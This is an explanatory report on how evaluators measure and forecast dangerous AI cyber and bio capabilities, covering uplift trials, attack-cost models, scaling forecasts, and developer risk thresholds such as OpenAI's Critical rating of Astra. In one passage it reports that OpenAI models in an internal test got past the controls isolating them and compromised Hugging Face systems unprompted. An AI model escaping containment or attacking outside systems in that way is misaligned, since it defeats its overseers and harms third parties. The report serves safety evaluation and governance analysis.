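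The step scores suggest that AI helps novices. The completion rates don't show a benefit, but the data are too thin to conclude that there is none. The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut completions to about a quarter or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need roughly 250 people in each group.

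The researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results, and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Across three independent tasks, a gain of 1.42 would compound to 1.42³, or almost 2.9. But the tasks weren't independent, and in the same analysis they estimated the uplift for the three core tasks together at 1.32.

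The trial also measured how much help novices got from the models, which may be less than the models could provide. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users, or users whose model watched and corrected their work, might do better. The results are therefore a fair estimate of how much mid-2025 chatbots help ordinary novices, but a poor upper limit on how much AI could help.

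### Where attackers spend their resources

Cyber researchers have often estimated uplift without running trials. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for the stages of an attack where AI could reduce the attacker's costs most. They reviewed over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and picked seven typical kinds of attack. Then they identified the costly stages and chose tests of the skills those stages require. The last step of the method is to estimate from the test results how much a model would cut the attacker's costs.

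Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks without AI, giving the working days and expenses for each of seven stages. Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the total resources. Such a stage isn't necessarily where most attempts fail, since a patient attacker might always complete it. Preparing the malicious tools was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and averaged 36% of the resources. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19%.

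Because the costs of the stages add up, help at one stage can save no more than that stage's share of the total. If a model made preparing the tools free, the average attack would cost 36% less, and an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 1.6 times as many. The chances of success at each stage multiply, so in the four-stage example, a model that made stage 3 certain would multiply the chance of finishing by 20. Counting costs makes sense for skilled attackers, who would often succeed anyway and could use AI to attack more often. It could badly understate the effect on a novice, who may be unable to complete a stage however much they spend.

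Rodriguez and colleagues tested an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection and hiding who was responsible (40%), followed by writing malicious software (30%), researching targets (11%) and exploiting flaws (6%). They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, and that other evaluations covered evasion too little.

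Such profiles can change quickly. Evasion was the strongest area in the 2025 profile but the weakest in Irregular's 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra. The tests were different, but a defender who had planned around the earlier profile would have needed to revise the plan.

A more basic problem is that these scores measure a model working alone, so anyone using the framework has to infer the saving. A model with a 30% success rate might do nearly all the work if a person can spot failures quickly and run it again, or save nothing if checking each answer takes as long as doing the job by hand. Rodriguez and colleagues list better measures, such as the time a task takes with and without AI, but they report success rates.

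### From benchmark scores to expected harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), a team led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, went further by converting estimates for each stage into money. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they built nine models of different attacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a successful attempt. Their detailed example concerns criminal groups of about ten people who hold smaller companies' data to ransom.

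They first estimated the number of groups. They assumed that about 200 criminal groups of this size carry out ransom attacks, that 40% of these go after companies of the relevant size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in by exploiting a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups.

Each group makes about 200 attempts a year. This is a compromise between an estimate of what ten people could manage (150) and one based on past attacks (350).

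An attempt succeeds only if it gets through every stage in a standard list of attackers' tactics. The stages include moving between machines (65% chance of success), collecting data (90%) and encrypting it (80%). The chance of getting through all the stages is 6.4%.

A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this. The ransom adds an average of $165,000, because only about 30% of victims pay. The expected harm is therefore

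10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The estimates so far assume that attackers get no useful help from AI. To estimate the effect of AI help, Murray and colleagues ranked tasks by difficulty from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench (a set of 40 real software flaws). They asked nine security experts how each estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve every task up to a given level. The experts gave best guesses and ranges, discussed their disagreements and then revised their answers. A computer drew values from these ranges many times to produce a range for the total harm.

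One model required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts for the other eight. They also had it make estimates for the ransomware model, to compare its answers with the human experts'. The table uses Claude's most likely values for AI as capable as the best of late 2025, with the number of attempts left unchanged. Multiplying most likely values gives only a rough estimate, so Murray and colleagues sample from the full ranges instead.

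| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |
| Expected harm per year | $102 million | About $240 million |

Most of the increase comes from the chance of success, which rises by a factor of 1.7. Moving between machines, collecting data, controlling the malicious software and encrypting files together contribute a factor of only about 1.15. The rest must come from other stages, such as getting into the network. A defender could use this breakdown to decide what to strengthen first.

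The totals are much less reliable than the method. Murray and colleagues thought there could plausibly be from 1 to 40 groups, and that range alone would put the harm without AI anywhere from $10 million to $410 million. Human experts also expected much larger increases from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The two kinds of expert agreed closely on the chance of passing each stage but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, which no test of a model measures.

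Some of the results look like artefacts. In two of the nine models, late-2025 AI reduced the expected harm. The simulated experts' reasoning was that AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, but the ranges they gave were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

Some benchmarks are also only weakly related to the stages they are used to measure. Cybench has no test of ransom negotiation, but the researchers used it for that stage because nothing better was available. Leading models have since saturated Cybench, so estimates based on it can't reflect further improvement.

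### How much should evaluators rely on uplift?

Uplift tracks harm more closely than a model's own score does, because it measures what people can do with the model that they couldn't do without it. Cyber ranges and time horizons don't measure people and AI working together. In the four-stage example, a developer who tested the model without users might record a complete failure and miss that the model made its users five times as likely to succeed.

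The main practical objection is that trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025, after OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models, and published the results six months later. Trials are also expensive and can test only existing models. Evaluators could run them occasionally and use the results to interpret cheaper tests. If novices with AI do three times as well on written questions but only 1.4 times as well in the laboratory, evaluators have some idea of how much to discount written results. But one comparison between different people and tasks is not enough to settle the discount, which could shrink as models get better at guiding physical work.

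Small samples are hard to justify because a developer might treat an inconclusive result as reassuring. Counting completed steps helps with small samples, since many more people get partway than finish. But the laboratory trial showed that progress on individual steps may not lead to completing the whole task, so evaluators still need enough people to measure both.

Murray and colleagues defend expert estimates by arguing that published numbers let critics find exactly where they disagree. This is a good reason to write the numbers down, since anyone deciding whether to release a model has to make similar guesses anyway, but it doesn't make the guesses accurate. The estimates are most useful for comparing stages within one attack and least useful for forecasting losses in dollars.

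Measured uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. If trials compare each new model with its predecessor, five successive releases could each show only a 1.4-fold uplift, although together they made users 5.4 times as likely to succeed. Comparing every model with no AI avoids this, but that comparison is becoming artificial. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries in ordinary search engines to keep their internet group free of AI.

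Per-stage uplift stops being useful once a model can complete the whole task alone. GPT-6.2 Astra always solved AISI's Zero Energy range, so a trial of novices using the model there would mostly measure whether they could start it and let it run without interfering. Evaluators could still compare the model's completion rate with that of unaided novices, but if no novice succeeds, the ratio is undefined and evaluators can report only the difference in percentage points.

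The important unknowns then are how many people would try and how often. Murray and colleagues describe the same difficulty with amateurs who might start attacking industrial sites that they leave alone today. Both numbers start at zero, so there is no baseline to multiply. Biological projects still need a person to do the lab work, so uplift should stay informative there for longer, at least until novices can hand that work to automated laboratories.

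## How does the choice of score change a forecast?

The simplest way to forecast a dangerous capability is to extend a line through past scores until it reaches some chosen level. The forecast depends on the score, the token budget, the level and the shape of the line. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, is a good test case because models have since finished it.

### A forecast from two points

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026. Someone in February could have used these two results to forecast when models would complete the range.

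The average had risen by 8.1 steps in 18 months, or 0.45 steps a month. At that pace, the remaining 22.2 steps would take another 49 months, until March 2030. But the average had grown 5.8-fold, doubling every 7.1 months. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would reach 32 steps in February 2027.

Claude Mythos Preview first finished the range in April 2026, with 100 million tokens. The straight-line forecast had predicted a date almost four years later, and the doubling forecast a date ten months later.

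The two forecasts differ by three years because they assume different line shapes, and two data points aren't enough to show which shape is right. There is some reason to expect doubling, because if every step is equally hard, halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the average number of steps completed. That relationship breaks down near the end of the range, because no run can complete more than 32 steps.

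The token budget matters nearly as much. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps, so it needed one more doubling to reach 32. AISI didn't run GPT-4o with that budget. If GPT-4o had improved in the same proportion as Opus 4.6, the straight line would reach 32 in December 2027 and the doubling trend would reach it in September 2026. If GPT-4o had gained nothing from the extra tokens, both dates would be a month or two earlier.

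The last problem is using an average of 32 steps as the target, because reaching it requires every run to finish, while a first completion requires only one. A model with a completion rate of 7% has an even chance of finishing at least once in ten runs. If all the steps were equally hard, a model would reach that rate at an average of only 10.6 steps.

| Token budget | Trend | Target | Forecast date |
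|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Straight line | Average of 32 steps | March 2030 |
| 10 million | Doubling | Average of 32 steps | February 2027 |
| 100 million | Straight line | Average of 32 steps | December 2027 |
| 100 million | Doubling | Average of 32 steps | September 2026 |
| 100 million | Doubling | Average of 10.6 steps | October 2025 |

The last forecast was too early, because Opus 4.6 passed 10.6 steps and still failed all ten runs. The late steps are evidently harder than the early ones. But the last two rows give a window that contains the true date.

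The average stayed close to the doubling trend. With the larger budget, the trend would have put the average at 22 steps in May 2026 and 28.5 in August. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April, and UK AISI and CAISI reported 28.5 for the leading American models in July. So the original doubling forecast gave too late a date mainly because it used the wrong budget and the wrong target, not because progress suddenly sped up. This explanation relies on a guess about GPT-4o, and in February there was little reason to trust the doubling trend over the straight line.

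### Are sudden jumps real?

Completions on The Last Ones jumped from none in ten runs to three in ten within two months. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such jumps are real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of them come from how researchers score the answers.

Their argument starts from the finding that a model's error in predicting each token usually falls smoothly as the model grows. If every token in an L-token answer is equally hard and the model gets each one right with probability p, the chance of a perfect answer is about p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p). For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the expected number of errors from 2 to 1 to 0.25 and increases the chance of a perfect answer from 8% to 33% to 77%. For longer answers,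 the chance of a perfect answer rises later and more steeply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Ability appeared abruptly in the larger models when they required an exact answer of four or five digits, but improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance, so the earlier scores of zero had come partly from tests too small to detect rare successes.

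Over 92% of the claims of sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, involved one of two all-or-nothing scores. Choosing a harsher score even created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are Mirage* drew the optimistic conclusion that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable.

Later researchers found that some jumps remain under smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice tests by the probability a model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still began to rise only after the model's general prediction error fell below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists other examples, including modular arithmetic and some translation tasks.

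The same survey criticises a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the total rise in scores by the typical rise from one model to the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise of 85 points divided by the typical rise of 10 gives 8.5. This is below their threshold for a jump, even though the last model scores far higher than the others.

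*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training small models to do addition several times, changing only the random starting conditions. The results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous score. When results cluster this way, the average over many training runs could improve gradually while each model either had the ability or lacked it. Developers train their largest models only a few times, so a smooth trend might show how likely the next model is to have an ability, but not whether it will.

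The harm itself may be all-or-nothing. An intruder who completes many steps of an attack but never reaches a company's database steals no data from it.

Schaeffer and colleagues show that a jump in completions may be predictable, but a predictable jump can still be dangerous. Predicting it also requires measuring the smoother quantity in advance and knowing how it translates into completions. Small errors in that quantity can produce large errors in the forecast completion rate. For example, a forecast that a model will pass each of 32 equally hard steps 95% of the time implies a completion rate of 19%. If the forecast pass rate is off by two percentage points, the actual completion rate could be 10% or 38%.

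### Forecasting through a smoother measure

METR (2024) recommended that developers measure dangerous capabilities on a continuous, evenly spaced scale rather than with a single pass mark, partly because such a scale allows forecasting. A developer could then estimate how close its models were to needing new safeguards and set a safety buffer in the same units.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to forecast a benchmark score. The one-step methods predict the score directly from a model's release date or the computing used to train it. The two-step methods first predict a general measure of ability, then use that to predict the score. One such measure is the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks. Another is an Elo rating, calculated from people's votes between pairs of chatbot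 answers.

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* tested its methods on past results for 38 models from a public leaderboard, then used a two-step method to forecast how well the best AI agents would do. It made separate forecasts for high and low elicitation, basing the high forecasts on the best publicly reported scores. This is a sensible way to handle token budgets because it shows how much a forecast depends on evaluators' effort. The leaderboard results are weaker evidence that the methods would work for a long attack, where one hard step can block a model that is improving at everything else.

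Progress on individual tasks is also much less regular than progress on a whole suite. In summer 2026 work on test budgets, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. So a forecast of the average can be accurate even when a forecast for a single task is badly wrong.

### Rates too small to observe

Evaluators may also want to forecast how often an existing model, rather than a better one, would succeed over more attempts at a task it has never completed. This matters because an attack that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will probably fail every time in ten test runs but may well succeed after release.

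The most direct way to measure a low success rate is to keep running the test. If the success rate is p, the first success takes 1/p runs on average. A run of The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, each success would cost about $85,000. Estimating the rate to within roughly a third would take about ten successes, or $850,000. The method has no built-in bias, but it is practical only for short tasks such as the arithmetic problems that Schaeffer and colleagues used.

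Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to predict from a small number of failed prompts whether any of a much larger number would get a model to give dangerous information. A prompt that fails still has some small chance of getting a harmful answer. They measured that chance for each prompt and studied how the highest chances grew with the number of prompts.

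Suppose the best 1 in 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁴ chance of working, and the best 1 in 1,000 has a 10⁻³ chance. The exponent shrinks in size by a quarter, from −4 to −3. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The best 1 in 10,000 would then have a 10^−2.25 chance, or 0.6%, and the best 1 in 100,000 a 10^−1.69 chance, or 2%. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest chances in the sample.

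They tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is good for an event missing from the sample, but a forecast of 1% could still mean a true risk anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all their tests of the most effective prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts underestimated it 72% of the time, which is a serious fault in a safety test.

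Risk can also build up without any especially effective prompt. If each of 10,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The method would be hard to apply to a cyber range. Jones and colleagues could mostly calculate the chance of a specific answer from the model's own probabilities, without generating the answer thousands of times. That shortcut isn't available for an attack that takes millions of tokens and has many possible routes. The method also assumes that later prompts resemble the ones in the test, which would not be true of attackers who learn from their failures.

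For long tasks, evaluators have estimated the end-to-end success rate by multiplying the pass rates at each milestone, as Google DeepMind did in its self-proliferation tests. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested this method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), using ten tasks that models could complete often enough to compare the estimate with the measured success rate. They ran each task 100 times in full and 100 times from each milestone.

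When the researchers counted a full run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with the correct final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low. Models were reaching the answer by routes that the milestones didn't cover, even though the researchers had picked tasks with a strong natural order. Real attacks usually offer more routes, so the error could be larger.

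Estimates based on expert help did even worse and had little relation to the true success rates. In this method, an expert goes through a model's proposed actions, starting with the one the model considers most likely, and picks the first that would make progress. Choosing proposal number i multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even choosing the first proposal halves the estimate, so a model that needs no help over ten choices still gets an estimate of about 1 in 1,000.

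Stage pass rates alone also don't determine the chance of success over many attempts, which depends on whether the attacker keeps their progress after a failure. Suppose a task has four stages, each with a 1% chance of success per try, and an attacker has 100 tries in total across all stages. The chance of finishing is about one in a million if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but 1.8% if the attacker keeps each stage once it is passed.

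*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* applies this to a test with ten failures at each of four milestones. From that record, we can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completion stays below 1% for up to 169 tries if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 tries if they erase none. An intruder who keeps stolen passwords after a failed attempt is closer to the second case, so 10 is the safer limit to use for cyber attacks unless defenders can reliably remove intruders and undo their gains.

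### How fast are cyber capabilities doubling?

Unlike a list of 32 steps, the time horizon gives forecasters a scale with no fixed maximum. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models on its short cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

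Other estimates for roughly the same period are similar. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024 but 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The AISI and Lyptus figures aren't strictly comparable because AISI used an 80% success rate and Lyptus used 50%. Lyptus's two figures also show that the estimate depends heavily on the year the trend starts.

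AISI tested how much its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This did not test the effect of the token limit, which was 2.5 million per task for every model. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million in its later work on test budgets, the trend for models released over the previous year became about 60% steeper. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low limit holds them back more and makes progress look slower.

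| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 5.9-fold | 16 months |
| 2.9 months (if the February trend were 60% steeper) | 17-fold | 10 months |

The last row is only illustrative, because AISI made the 60% comparison on a different set of models from the February estimate. Even so, someone planning defences for the next year would plan very differently depending on which row they used. The steeper trend is more relevant to attackers who can afford long runs, and token prices tend to fall. But AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and none longer than 12 hours, so any forecast of multi-day horizons goes well beyond the data.

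How far a model is above the trend also depends on the score. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones within weeks of each other. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 only 2 to 3 months ahead. Most of those benchmarks test how well models exploit software flaws, where Mythos Preview had its largest lead.

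### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore the time defenders have to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes available to everyone. Evaluators measure this lag by finding an earlier closed model with a score similar to the open model's and counting the months between their releases.

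In July 2026, AISI reported that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-to-7-month range comes largely from using two scores for one model, GLM-5.2. The table adds Kimi K3, with lags calculated from its results on The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Score | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Success on short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
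| GLM-5.2 | Average steps on The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Success on short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Average steps on The Last Ones | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Over 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Average steps on The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | At least one completion in ten runs | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 months |

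GLM-5.2's lag also depends on which part of the range an evaluator looks at. The model reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model in AISI's comparison, so it had no lag until it stalled.

AISI considers the range weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. That is a good statistical reason to prefer the 4-month figure as a measure of general cyber skill. But a defender worried about unaided attacks on whole networks should give more weight to the range, since a model can do well on short tasks and still not be able to connect them.

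Kimi K3's 3-month lag is the most alarming figure in the table, but also the least certain, because it depends on one successful run. In ExploitBench, the model failed to use any of the 41 browser flaws to run its own code, while the strongest models succeeded with 20 on average. Kimi K3 had therefore not yet reached the level needed to calculate a lag on that score.

The lag between closed and open models can shrink without open models getting closer in ability. When time horizons were doubling every 8 months, a lag of 6 to 10 months meant that the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 5 months on the short tasks means they can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.1 times as long. The gap in ability may have hardly changed, even though defenders now have less time before open models catch up.

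## What do risk thresholds require, and what evidence has triggered them?

Developers use forecasts partly to prepare for when their own rules will require stronger safeguards. Most of those rules set the threshold in qualitative terms, such as "meaningful" help or "hardened" targets, so someone has to decide which test results meet it. OpenAI made that decision in 2026 for Astra, the first model it placed at the top level of its framework.

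### The score behind the wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three areas of risk. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of risk. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

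| Threshold | What the model must do | Score this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Uplift |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help | Uplift or completion |
| Cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations | Uplift at the bottleneck, or completion |
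| Cyber, Critical | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carry out a whole new kind of attack | Completion |
| AI self-improvement, High | Help each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Uplift |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or make progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Comparison with people, or speed of progress |

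None of these thresholds depends on the average number of steps completed, and none specifies a success rate, a number of runs or a token budget. The word "can" therefore covers both a model that produces one working exploit in a hundred attempts and a model that never fails. The High threshold for biology is more precise about its baseline. It compares models with the tools available in 2021, so a series of small gains between releases can't hide a large total.

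OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" that it sets in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the real threshold, or ask for "deep dives" such as expert testing and laboratory studies. It relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a test score alone doesn't determine its conclusion. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

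Anthropic's early policies set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. The company promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic revised the policy substantially in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates industry-wide recommendations from the company's own safety roadmap and risk reports. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In version 3.0, Anthropic described this in terms of AI doubling the rate of progress, which no single test of a model can measure, and it clarified the definition in April.

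The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its cyber threshold by uplift, meaning that a model must help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends partly on the number of attackers, so a test score alone can't show whether a model has reached the threshold. The company also sets alert thresholds on its tests, below the level it is concerned about. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the cyber threshold itself.

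California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice also let developers choose the test and the passing score. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. Developers that sign the Code must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI (2026) still uses its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing these risks and applies parts of it to meet the legal requirements.

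The legal definitions can cover smaller disasters than a company's own. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model could pose such a risk without reaching any of OpenAI's thresholds, which concern harm to thousands of people. OpenAI's compliance document uses the legal definitions.

### How Astra reached Critical

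A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber attacks if, without human guidance, it can produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened" critical systems. (A zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw its makers don't know about.) A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

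On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately tightened control over Astra's weights and its access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

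According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI models in an internal cyber test got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, and Astra wasn't involved. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, although it had not yet rated any model Critical.

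OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it covered. Many Astra workloads were still on hold as a precaution, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

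OpenAI's Preparedness Framework said the company would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out what those safeguards were. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

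On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. It cited Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, its results on newer flaws and two tests led by the company's own experts. According to the system card, the experts gave Astra the goal of compromising a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened. They supervised it for safety but didn't suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra could use up to 64 sub-agents.

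After 29 hours, Astra had a complete chain of exploits for the browser. The experts then found that the version they had tested lacked some of the released product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It completed its attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

The evidence for the two conditions differs considerably.

| Evidence | Unknown flaws in many hardened systems | Whole attacks on hardened targets |
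|---|---|---|
| Perfect score on ExploitBench | Weak, because the flaws were already known | Very little |
| Test on newer flaws | Some, because Astra also found two unknown flaws | Very little |
| OpenAI's expert-led tests | Strong for two systems | Some, for attacks on single products |
| Irregular's tests on real products | Several more systems, but none fully hardened | Some |
| AISI's Zero Energy range | Some | Strong for an intruder already inside the network |

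OpenAI's explanation of the rating closely follows the first condition. The expert-led tests are the best evidence that Astra meets it, since they required Astra to find new flaws and turn them into complete attacks on real products. But two products may not count as "many", and the framework defines neither "many" nor "hardened". OpenAI also doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the tests show that Astra can complete such attacks but not how often it succeeds.

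In outside tests by Irregular, Astra exploited previously unknown flaws in products including a database system and a mobile device. However, one browser exploit worked with its sandbox switched off, and Irregular reported that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular may have used harder targets or given Astra less time than OpenAI's experts did. Either way, the evidence supported the first condition better for some hardened systems than for many.

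The strongest evidence for the second condition came three months later, when both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. AISI emphasises that it had not planted a route for them to find, which is relevant to whether their attacks were "novel". Constantin reports that AISI said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. They do so on different grounds from OpenAI's original ones, so they don't establish how many hardened products Astra can exploit. They also leave some doubt about the second condition, because the models didn't have to break in from outside.

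OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so the halt ended within two days of the designation. It limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first and added monitoring that could stop an agent mid-task. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Most of the extra caution came in the 25 days when OpenAI could neither confirm the level nor rule it out.

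The choice of score also affects how good the safeguards look. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have a 59% chance of getting at least one request past Astra's refusals. Other safeguards might still stop the attacker, and these requests were unusually hard to refuse. For another set of tests, OpenAI reports a stricter score, which counts Astra as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts.

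### Anthropic's threshold and a forecast

In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

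This approach gives developers more time to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes what the company calls a lagging indicator, which is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A developer that waited for this would strengthen its safeguards only after several months of unusually rapid progress. OpenAI pairs the measure with an earlier sign, a research agent better than human scientists, and its framework also calls for extreme caution with models that the company forecasts will reach Critical.

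A forecast is hard for outsiders to check. Unlike an exploit, which a software company can reproduce, the performance of a future model can't be tested yet. Poor results from current models don't refute the forecast either, because it concerns later ones. Anthropic could make such a forecast easier to test by publishing the rate of progress it expects, when it expects to see it, and what result would change its mind.

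### Ruling in and ruling out

A genuine completion is strong evidence that a model can do a task, but a few failed runs don't prove that it can't. A low partial score can support the conclusion that the model can't do the task, although a high average partial score doesn't prove that it can finish.

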